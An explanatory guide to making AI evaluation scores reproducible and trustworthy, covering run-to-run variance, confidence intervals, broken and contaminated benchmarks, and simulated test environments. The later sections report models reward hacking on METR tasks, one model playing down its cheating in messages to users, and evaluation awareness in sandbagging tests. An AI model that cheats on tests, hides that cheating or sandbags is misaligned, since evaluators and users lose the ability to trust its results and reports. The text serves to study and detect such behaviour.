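Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports the results of giving the same model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

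The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20 gets 0, but it gets 0.1 if it subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 first and then adds 0.1. A provider's server processes many customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. This shifts the probabilities very slightly, which is enough to change the choice when two tokens are almost tied. An answer can therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at that moment.

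The researchers then rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions stayed the same at any batch size, and all 1,000 answers matched. The change slowed the system. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. Customers of a hosted model usually cannot make this change.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much such differences affect scores by running models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Across the 12, one small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, and about 1 point on a set of 500 mathematics problems. Doing the calculations with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers removed nearly all the variation.

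The two groups disagree about why the order of additions changes. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to how a chip schedules parallel work. Thinking Machines argues that the cause is the server's changing load, and that a server given exactly the same set of requests returns the same answers. Either way, a second team that uses a hosted model cannot count on getting the same text.

Rounding also affects runs at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding barely changes token probabilities near 0 or 1 but significantly affects those between 0.2 and 0.8, where it can alter the text the software picks.

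Setting the temperature to zero for repeatability can also change what a test measures. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero, in the same harness. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises against adjusting the temperature to reduce variance. The shop should test at the temperature its customers will get.

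### How far apart identical runs can be

Differences grow when a model acts over many steps, because each action affects what the model sees next. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three openly available models in two harnesses at two temperatures, ten times each, on the 500 software repairs in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Within each set of ten runs with the same settings, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread.

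They also traced one pair of runs. The model's reasoning was the same for the first 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the model searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

More recent models' scores also vary between runs, some more than others. *EvoWeb* (2026), which tests coding agents on 32 web applications, reports three full runs for each closed model. The standard deviation of the grades was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. The last two differed by 0.001 in the benchmark's main table, so ranking one above the other would mean nothing. Three runs give only a rough estimate of spread. Scores on a single task can vary much more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), an agent earned 19 of 28 points on an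 expense-reimbursement task in one run and none in another.

A system can score consistently and still perform badly. In *SWE-NFI* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve working code, one pairing of harness and model scored 0.0 in all five runs.

### Success in all of *k* attempts

Customers care whether an agent handles their own request correctly, rather than how well it does on average. Suppose an agent gives the right refund for a split order 90% of the time, and five customers each write in about one. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all five get the right refund is 0.9^5, or about 59%. Evaluators call the chance that all *k* attempts succeed pass^*k*. The similar-looking pass@*k* is the chance that at least one does.

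Whether pass@5 or pass^5 matters depends on who benefits from another try. A programmer who can run an agent five times and keep the best result should use pass@5. The shop should care about pass^5 for honest customers, but it also has to consider a fraudster who can repeat the same trick. If the agent resists 90% of the time, five tries give the fraudster a 41% chance of getting paid at least once.

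You can't calculate pass^*k* from the overall pass rate alone. An agent that passes every case 90% of the time will pass about 59% of cases five times in a row, while one that always passes nine cases out of ten and always fails the tenth will pass 90% of them five times in a row. Real suites fall between these extremes. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks per run in one of the two harnesses. If it had been equally likely to solve every task, it would have solved only about 0.5% of them five times in a row. The measured figure was 15.5%, because it solved some tasks almost every time.

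So evaluators have to calculate the measure case by case. If a case passed *c* of *m* runs, Bjarnason and colleagues count all the ways of choosing *k* of those runs and take the share in which every chosen run passed:

pass^*k* for one case = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

Here C(*c*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *c*. They then average over the cases. For a case that passed nine of ten runs, C(9, 5) is 126 and C(10, 5) is 252, so pass^5 is 50%. El Filali and Bedar use the simpler formula (*c*/*m*)^*k*, which gives 59%. With few runs, this formula overestimates pass^*k* on average.

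Repeated runs also show which results are unstable. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one configuration five times on 32 combinations of task and simulated user. Fifteen passed every time, one failed every time and 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. About 47% passed all five runs and 97% passed at least one, yet the benchmark's overall quality index barely changed between runs (mean 67.28 out of 100, standard deviation 0.94). A single informal run would have recorded each of the 16 unstable combinations as a pass or a failure, and a second team would have found many of them reversed.

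### Computing the uncertainty

A score on 500 cases is an estimate of how the agent would do on all requests of that kind. The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the true value because of chance. For a pass rate *p* on *n* independent cases, it is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval. About 95% of intervals made this way contain the true value. The new agent passes 410 of 500 cases, or 82%. Its standard error is 1.7 points, so its interval is 82% plus or minus 3.4 points. The old agent passes 395, or 79%, with a standard error of 1.8 points.

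The new agent is 3 points ahead. If the manager treats the two results as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is

SE(difference) = √(SE₁² + SE₂²) = √(1.72² + 1.82²) ≈ 2.5 points

The difference is then 3 points plus or minus 4.9, which leaves open anything from 1.9 points worse to 7.9 points better.

This ignores useful information, because both agents ran on the same cases. Some requests are easy for both agents and others are hard for both, and neither kind helps show which agent is better. A paired comparison uses the difference *d* on each case: +1 if only the new agent passes, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 if both pass or both fail.

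SE(paired) = (standard deviation of *d*) / √*n*

Suppose the new agent alone passes 40 cases, the old one alone passes 25, and they agree on the other 435. The average of *d* is 15/500, which is the same 3 points. Its standard deviation is about 0.36, so the standard error is 0.36/√500, or 1.6 points, and the difference is 3 points plus or minus 3.2.

That interval is a third narrower but still includes zero, so the manager can't yet say the new agent is better. She can say it is unlikely to be more than a fraction of a point worse on requests like these, which is close to what the shop set out to show. The engineers should still read the 25 cases that only the old agent passed, because customers will notice those failures.

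The margin of error depends heavily on the total number of cases where the two agents disagree. If the new agent alone had passed 20 cases and the old one alone five, the lead would still be 15 cases, but the margin of error would shrink to 1.9 points and the interval would exclude zero.

Both formulas assume the cases are independent. Five wordings of the double refund are closer to one case than to five, because an agent that fails one will probably fail the others. Similarly, if the shop ran each case five times, it would have 2,500 results but still only 500 cases. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such comparisons, notes that treating repeated samples as independent understates the standard error. The usual remedy is to average the results within each case, or within each family of related cases, before computing anything else. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a finding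 that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

Making many comparisons raises the chance of a false positive. If the shop splits its results into 20 independent categories of request and checks each at the 95% level, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference between two equally good agents. The *evalci* library therefore corrects for every comparison made, including any a user might prefer to leave out of the report.

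### What repeated runs buy

Bjarnason and colleagues consider it unsound to judge an agent from a single run per task. They calculate that, at the median spread in their data, a team needs about nine runs of each agent to reliably detect a 2-point improvement, 36 runs to detect 1 point and two to detect 5 points. These figures apply to comparing two agents on one list of 500 tasks, and more runs on that list won't show how the agents would do on a different one.

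A single run with a proper confidence interval is better than this criticism suggests, and the worst practice is to report one run without any interval. At a score of 31.4% on 500 tasks, the standard error from the formula above is about 2.1 points, while the ten runs that averaged 31.4% had a standard deviation of 1.0 points. The interval is wider than the random spread between runs because it covers that variation as well as the choice of tasks. It does not cover anything that affects a whole run at once, such as a fault at the supplier, which only a second run on another day will reveal.

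Whether extra runs narrow the interval depends on where the uncertainty comes from. With *K* runs of each of *n* cases,

SE = √((*B* + *W*/*K*) / *n*)

where *B* measures how much the true pass rate varies between cases, and *W* how much results vary within a case from run to run. Running more often reduces only the second part. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, recommend estimating both by running 100 cases ten times each, then choosing a *K* large enough that *W*/*K* is much smaller than *B*.

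Suppose the shop's agent always passes half of the 500 cases and passes the other half 80% of the time. The standard error is 1.3 points with one run per case, 0.7 with five and 0.5 with 20. If a conversation costs 20 cents, testing both agents costs 200 dollars with one run per case, 1,000 with five and 4,000 with 20. Five runs look like good value, but the further gain from 20 does not seem worth another 3,000 dollars. If the agent instead always passes 450 cases and always fails the other 50, the standard error is 1.3 points however often the shop runs them, and the shop would do better to spend the money on new cases.

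More cases would also help show whether the 3-point lead is real. If it is, and the agents still disagree on 13% of cases, the shop would need about 1,100 cases with one run each for an 80% chance that the paired interval excludes zero. With an unpaired comparison, it would need about 2,700.

Rerunning only the failed cases costs less than rerunning the whole suite, but counting a later pass as a pass can only raise the score. Rerunning unstable cases is a sensible way to investigate them, but the extra results should be left out of the reported score.

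### When a small suite is enough

A small suite is enough when the effect is large. El Filali and Bedar point out that early in development, a change often makes an obvious difference, so even a few imperfect tests help. If the old agent passes ten gift-card cases and the new one fails all ten, chance is a poor explanation, because two equally good agents would split ten disagreements that way about once in 1,000 times. The engineers can start looking for the fault without waiting for the other 490 cases.

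The separate set of past failures can also stay small, because it only needs to show whether a known fault has come back. One double refund is enough to show that the fault is back, though unstable cases still need several runs each.

A team can also cut a large benchmark down for routine use. *DeltaSelect* (2026) describes comparing a baseline with a candidate on a small, fixed selection of tasks. The resulting score is meant only for that comparison, and the method accounts only for randomness between runs. A shop could check each small edit to the agent's instructions on such a selection and keep the full 500 cases for the version it plans to release.

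Small test suites measure small differences poorly. On a test of 30 problems, each answer is worth more than 3 percentage points, which is one reason rounding alone could move scores so far on AIME'24.

### Keeping every response, and letting someone else try

An informal run often leaves only a percentage and a few memorable screenshots. If a second team gets a different percentage, it has no detailed records to compare with its own. The suite therefore needs full logs, just as the staff's afternoon of testing did. The International Network also advises evaluators to keep the verdicts of any automated judge and to label each log as a debugging run, a tuning run or a final run. Without labels, a promising result from a half-finished version can easily end up in the final table.

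Full records also let people reanalyse a test without paying to run it again. If the payment company objects to a scoring rule, the shop can apply a different one to the saved conversations. The paired comparison also requires results for each case, because someone who has only the totals, 410 and 395, can work out the unpaired margin of error of 4.9 points but not the paired margin of 3.2.

The maintainers of *inspect_evals*, an open collection of more than 70 evaluations, regularly try to reproduce other people's results. The UK AI Security Institute created the collection with two partner organisations, and volunteers rewrite published benchmarks to run in its common software. Abbas and colleagues explain that the maintainers run leading models on part of each rewritten benchmark and investigate if the score is not within 5% of the published one. They find deviations fairly common because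 the original researchers often didn't publish the exact configuration, such as the temperature or the version of a hosted service they called.

Some of the deviations must also be due to chance. To save money, contributors often test a random subset, limited to 100 dollars or to 10 to 20% of the data. Suppose the published score is 80% and a contributor runs 100 items from a much larger benchmark. The standard error is 4 points, so a correct version would miss the published score by more than 5 points about one time in five. The 5% rule is a reasonable way to decide when to look more closely, but on a subset of that size a miss is weak evidence of a mistake, and a match doesn't rule one out.

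The shop and the payment company can apply the same reasoning to their scores of 82% and 74%. Treated as separate samples, the scores differ by 8 points plus or minus 5.1, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The engineers compare the two sets of logs case by case. In most of the cases that passed only at the shop, the payment company's conversation stops after the tenth step, just before the refund. The payment company's test software stops at ten steps by default, while the shop had allowed 20 but never written that down.

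## Checking that a repeatable score means what it says

The payment company raises its limit to 20 steps, runs the 500 cases again and gets 82%, the same as the shop. Then an engineer reads some of the conversations the new agent passed and notices that it keeps opening the notes on the order. The shop had exported its orders at the end of the quarter, after employees had dealt with the requests, so in 60 of the 500 cases the notes contain the employee's decision, such as "refunded 18 dollars, one mug". The new agent copies that decision, which wouldn't be in the notes on a live customer's order.

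The payment company got the same score because it used the same order data, including the mistake, just as the neighbour got the same wrong weight by using the cook's scale. The main argument against relying on systematic suites is that people trust a consistent score even when it is wrong. Repeating the run would not have exposed the notes, and a confidence interval accounts only for random variation.

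The fault also doesn't show in the total score. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) compares older models' scores on the knowledge test MMLU with newer models' scores on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The newer models score markedly higher, but the totals can't show whether this is due to greater knowledge or earlier exposure to the questions. To find out, someone has to look at individual questions and answers.

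### Passing without doing the task

Reward hacking means getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the work the test was meant to measure. A scorer checks some visible sign of success, such as whether a program passes its tests, and a capable agent may find an easier way to produce that sign. The total score doesn't distinguish passes obtained this way from legitimate ones.

In June 2026, METR ran GPT‑5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on its suite of software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

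The suite measures a model's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, that a model would complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it may finish them much faster. To estimate the horizon, METR runs a model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results. Such a curve can be written as

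P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time a person needs and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is *h*, because the formula gives one half when *t* equals *h*.

The curve depends on which runs count as successes. METR published the result for GPT‑5.6 Sol under three rules.

| How the cheating attempts count | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
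|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard practice) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (METR discards them) | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three estimates come from the same runs, yet the highest is more than 20 times the lowest. The middle interval extends to 11,400 hours, about five and a half years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

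Each rule has a weakness. Counting cheating as failure gives the model no credit for tasks it could have solved honestly. Counting it as success treats finding the answer in a hidden file as equal to working it out. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for placing the curve. METR also regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current suite, a range that includes the two higher estimates and much of the interval around the lowest.

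The systematic test did not establish how risky the model was, so METR had to rely on informed judgement. It concluded that GPT‑5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and would not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve the post.

OpenAI reports that, in an earlier case, METR's estimate for GPT‑5.4 fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers removed the successes that came from reward hacking.

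METR believes prompts and the exact wording of a task also affect how often a model cheats. A cheating rate therefore describes a model's behavior in a particular test. In the system card for GPT‑5.6, OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute saw attempted cheating in 12% of GPT‑5.6 Sol's samples on cyber tasks and 15% of GPT‑5.5's. OpenAI thinks training for greater persistence may have contributed to the cheating, because a persistent model sometimes keeps pursuing a task in ways the evaluators did not allow.

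The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the test again. An evaluator can also check how the agent succeeded. In ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, a model has to retrieve a hidden code, and an AI judge then checks that it used the intended weakness. Neither measure reliably catches a trick nobody expected, so someone also has to read the successful runs themselves, not just the agent's closing summary. When the UK institute gave GPT‑5.6 Sol machine-learning tasks with impossibly high targets, the model often played down its cheating or left it out of messages to the user, while calling it cheating in its reasoning.

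### Broken tasks

A broken task can make a score too low or too high. Correct work fails if the tests require something the instructions never mention, and incomplete work passes if the tests check too little.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove such faults. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and 500 made it into the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 of those 500, chosen because the company's model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

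In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required unnecessary details. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a repair that had fixed three.

The auditors chose problems that were especially likely to have faults, so the 59.4% error rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 problems were sound, the overall rate would be about 16%. But an audit of problems that a model keeps failing is unlikely to find tests that are too easy to pass.

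OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and these went through two reviews. In one, AI agents investigated the tasks and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. The reviews differed most on tests that check too little, which the engineers reported in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agent review in 4.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The true share may be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

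The best models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If all 249 broken tasks had been impossible to pass, no model could have scored above 66%. Models must therefore have passed many of them, perhaps because the tests were too loose, or the models guessed an unstated requirement or already knew the answer.

The shop can start with the 65 cases that both agents fail. If it took the expected answers from what employees did last quarter, some of those answers will be employees' mistakes. Someone who knows the refund policy should work through a sample of the cases without seeing the expected answers. The shop then has to apply any correction to both agents' scores.

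### Material the model has already seen

Contamination occurs when a model has been trained on the test material or can find the answer during the test. SWE-bench Verified is especially prone to this because its problems and solutions come from public software projects, which many companies also use as training data.

OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT‑5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly specify. The model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes.

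The researchers then had GPT‑5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, while another model judged how much they revealed. Gemini 3 Flash, given only one task's identifier, produced details of the problem and its solution, including the exact line numbers. All three models had memorized some of the tasks. This proves that the models had been exposed to those tasks, but it doesn't show how many points of any score came from memorization.

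An agent can also find the answer to a task while it works. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. The shop's order notes leak answers in the same way.

Evaluators can write new tasks, keep them private, and check whether a model can recite them. They can also mark the files with a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that lets developers find the material and leave it out of training. But secrecy makes results harder for others to reproduce. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that evaluators should normally publish every question and answer, and that the added risk of contamination is manageable. OpenAI is putting more effort into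 privately written benchmarks. The shop can give the payment company all 500 cases in confidence, keep them off the internet, and draw new ones each quarter. It should also ask whether the supplier trains on customers' conversations, because every test run sends the cases to the supplier.

### Refusals

A model that refuses a task can get the same zero as a model that can't do it. OpenAI therefore asks evaluators to report how many samples refusals affected. When evaluators want to know the worst a model could do, developers sometimes give them a version that refuses less. For GPT‑5.5, OpenAI gave the UK institute one version representative of the launch model and another that refused fewer cyber tasks.

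Whether a refusal distorts the result depends on what the result is meant to show. If the shop's agent refuses a legitimate refund, the customer gets no money, so the case should count as a failure. But if it refuses because every artificial customer has the same suspicious card number, the engineers need to fix the test.

### Tests that a model recognises

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises, or appears to recognise, that it is being tested. The model might then behave better than usual, or it might sandbag, which means deliberately underperforming, for instance to hide an ability. OpenAI also raises the possibility that the model becomes careless because it believes nothing in the test is real. An evaluator who sees signs of awareness may therefore not know whether the score is too high or too low.

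Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT‑5.5 a reason to underperform deliberately, or "sandbag": a high score might lead its developer to remove the ability or block its release. On one task where it had an incentive to score below 50%, the model still answered 99.6% of questions correctly. But in 52% of the samples, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with 0% without the incentive. OpenAI reports that some samples explicitly called it a sandbagging or deception evaluation. The model may have had no inclination to sandbag, or it may have answered correctly because it recognised the test.

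The 52% comes from a single task and counts only suspicions that the model put into words, which may not have affected its answers. Across Apollo's samples, the figure was 22.1%. In a later comparison, OpenAI gives 16% for GPT‑5.6 Sol and 43% for a version of GPT‑5.5. Apollo warns that the lower figure could mean the newer model is less aware of being tested or that its awareness is harder to see. In one sandbagging test, GPT‑5.6 Sol was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples.

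No known setting turns this awareness off. Evaluators can report how often it appears, with and without the incentive, and make their tests more like ordinary use. When OpenAI simulated the model's deployment from real traffic, it found very little reasoning about grading or monitoring. The company suggests treating an evaluation where such reasoning appears much like a contaminated one. The shop can at least remove obvious clues, such as a refund tool named "dummy_payments" or 500 customers who all live at the same address.

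### Publishing only the best result

Even a sound test can mislead if a developer runs it many times and publishes only the best score. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test many variants there in private and choose which scores to make public. Meta tested 27 variants in one month before it released Llama 4.

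Suppose the shop writes 27 versions of the agent's instructions, all of which would pass 82% of requests in the long run, and tests each on its own random sample of 500 cases. The standard error of each score is about 1.7 points. On average, the best of 27 such scores is about two standard errors above the true value, or about 85.4%. If the shop publishes that score, it will be more than three points too high, even though each test was run properly. Meta's variants surely differed in quality, so some of the best one's lead would have been real.

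Training a model on data that resembles a test can similarly raise its score. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test drawn from the same kind of prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose that their experience of submitting models prompted the study. This is relevant when judging their claim that the leaderboard's policies are unfair, but it doesn't change the fact that picking the best of many scores inflates the result.

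The researchers accept that private testing can be useful. They recommend that the Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a company can test at once, perhaps to three. A company working alone can score its chosen candidate on cases it held back, and report how many versions it tried.

### Reading transcripts accountably

Much of the evidence for these faults came from people reading and judging tests, transcripts and reasoning. At METR, language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and several people then check the flagged runs before the scores become final. Correcting a misleading systematic score therefore relies partly on informal judgement, which brings back the problem that readers disagree. Readers can also miss faults, as the three experts did with many SWE-bench Verified problems.

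To hold the readers accountable, the shop can write down what disqualifies a run before they start reading. For example, a pass might not count if the agent used information that a live agent would not have. Nobody will foresee every trick, so the readers may add a rule later if they record it like any other change to the plan and apply it to both agents, including the runs they have already read.

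They should read successes as well as failures, because people tend to look harder at results they dislike. A good selection would be the cases where the two agents disagree, plus 60 randomly chosen passes from each agent. If 5% of an agent's passes are false, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. An engineer can remove the agents' names from the transcripts so that readers don't favour the update. The readers will see messages and tool calls, but perhaps not the model's reasoning, which OpenAI gave METR for its review.

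Two people should read each transcript and record their verdicts before discussing it, as with the testers' notes. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, the engineers formed their own view of a task before seeing the automated analysis, which reduced the risk that they would simply agree with it. A third person can settle disagreements, as long as both original verdicts stay on record.

A simple agreement rate can flatter the readers when most runs are clean. Suppose they read 200 transcripts. Both disqualify 20, the first reader alone disqualifies another eight, the second alone another four, and both accept 168. They agree on 94%, but two people who disqualified runs at random at those rates would agree on about 77%. Cohen's kappa, a measure for two readers, corrects for this:

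κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.940 − 0.774) / (1 − 0.774) ≈ 0.73

If kappa is low, the rule probably needs clearer wording.

Finally, the shop should report the result under each scoring method that a well-informed person could defend, as METR did. The readers find that the new agent passed 58 of the 60 cases with leaked decisions, always by copying the note. The old agent passed 43 of them and never opened the notes.

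| How the 60 cases count | New agent | Old agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As originally scored | 82.0% | 79.0% | +3.0 points |
| Not at all | 80.0% | 80.0% | 0 |
| The new agent's 58 copied passes become failures | 70.4% | 79.0% | −8.6 points |

If the shop publishes three results, everyone may quote the one they like. The shop should therefore name its main scoring rule in advance and show the others beside it.

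It can also repair the test. Here the engineers only have to delete the notes and run all 60 cases again with both agents, though repairs aren't always quick (one of METR's evaluations typically takes at least one to two weeks). The new agent now passes 46 cases, including eight that the old one fails, and the old one passes 43, including five that the new one fails. The totals become 79.6% for the new agent and 79.0% for the old one. The paired difference is 0.6 points plus or minus 3.1, so the update could be as much as 2.5 points worse than the old agent, which the original score had seemed to rule out.

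## Testing in simulated environments

Deleting the employees' decisions from the order notes makes the score on the shop's 500 cases fairer, but each case still uses messages that a customer wrote to the old agent. If the new agent asks which of two mugs arrived broken, the saved messages may not contain an answer. In a simulation, an artificial customer can answer the question. The agent's next step then depends on that answer, so an early misunderstanding can lead to a wrong payment, as it can with a real customer.

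Some failures only show up when a system acts. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, mentions a customer-service agent that processes the wrong refund or falsely claims to have done something.

### The parts of a simulation

The shop starts with the environment, a copy of the order database, the payment system and everything else the agent can reach. Each run needs a fixed starting state, such as one order in two parcels, one broken mug and no earlier refund. Singapore AISI advises evaluators to reproduce the live system's filters, tools and memory. If the live agent can see a customer's earlier conversations, the agent being tested should see some too.

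The agent also needs someone to deal with. One language model could play a customer who wants an $18 refund, has lost the order number and gets impatient after three questions, and another could play a fraudster.

Simulated tools should respond as the real ones do, including when they fail. If the live payment system sometimes pays and then times out before confirming, the simulated one should too, so that the test can reveal whether an agent simply tries again and pays twice.

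The software records every message, tool call and reply during a run. Before the next run, it restores the starting state and clears anything the agent has stored.

Finally, a judge evaluates the run. The judge can be a program that inspects the dummy payment system, a language model that reads the transcript, or a person. Singapore AISI recommends judging both the outcome and how the agent reached it. If the shop's agent must check the order, then the policy, then pay, the judge can require that sequence. If the agent is free to choose its own route, the same rule would fail good work, so the judge should check milestones, such as whether the order record ended up correct.

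### Ranges, auditing models and replays

A technical range is made of working software. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses cyber ranges, which are networks that experts build from computers, services and weaknesses so that an attacker has to get through one stage to reach the next. The institute had previously adapted public "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a model exploits a weakness to retrieve hidden text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes these puzzles as too simple and unrealistic for advanced systems, with little representation of defenders who watch for intruders.

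Evaluators can save a range and restore it exactly, and a program can check for the flag the same way every time. The model may still take a different path on each run, for the same reasons that its answers vary in any test. If the range is connected to the internet, online content and services will also have changed by the next run.

Petri, a tool from Anthropic, uses an auditing model to simulate the tested model's surroundings, so it doesn't need a working network. The auditor receives a written scenario, called a seed, and writes the user's messages, the tools' replies and the words of any other characters. It can also go back to an earlier point and try something different. Evaluators can reuse the seed, opening messages and settings exactly, but the auditor generates the rest anew in each run, so a colleague may be trusting in one run and suspicious in the next. Switching to a newer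 auditing model changes the test even if the seeds stay the same.

In a replay, the evaluator gives the candidate the request and history that an earlier model received in real use, then lets it continue. Everything up to that point is exact. But suppose the shop's old agent paid at once and the new one asks for a photo. The log doesn't show what the customer would have sent. The shop can either score just the request for a photo or have a language model invent the rest of the conversation, in which case that part is improvised again.

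Replays are useful for finding rare failures because developers have so many records. OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding agent, Codex. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious flags for GPT‑6 Astra, about one in 1,600 tasks, and 73 for the older GPT‑5.6 Sol, about one in 740. A test of 100 such tasks would probably have produced no serious flags for either model.

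### Ten attempts at a 32-step network

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps. It has four subnetworks and about 20 computers, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model was the first to do so, in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. A newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model then finished 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

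It is tempting to conclude that the success rate doubled. To see what ten runs support, an evaluator needs a different confidence interval from the one the shop used for its 500 cases. That formula works badly on small samples (for a model that fails all ten attempts, it gives an interval of zero width). Wilson's interval works better:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

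Here *p* is the share of successes, *n* is the number of runs and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval is about 11% to 60% for 3 successes in 10 runs, and about 31% to 83% for 6.

Two intervals can overlap even when the difference is real, so it helps to compare the results directly. Together, the two checkpoints succeeded in nine of 20 attempts. If they were equally able, nine successes would split at least this unevenly by chance about 37% of the time, so the runs alone do not establish an improvement. For an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%, AISI would have needed about 42 runs of each checkpoint.

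Other evidence makes an improvement more likely. The newer checkpoint also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* separates an "early" version of Mythos Preview from a much stronger "April" one, and notes that some people who thought the model no better than OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 were talking about the early version. The model's name was therefore not enough to identify which version someone had tested.

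AISI's result for GPT‑5.5 on The Last Ones was 2 of 10 when Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* covered it, and 3 of 10 in AISI's later post. With ten runs, a single success moves the score by ten percentage points, so this change is too small to support any conclusion.

Counting completed steps gets more information out of each run. The earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and the next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. But steps differ in difficulty, and a model that gets stuck on one hard step isn't tested on the later ones. Cooling Tower tests attacks on industrial equipment, but the earlier checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary office systems that come first, so AISI declined to conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

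Even three successes are enough to show that a model can do the task. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, an attacker with five independent tries has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. For this reason, OpenAI suggests that evaluators also consider the expected cost of each success.

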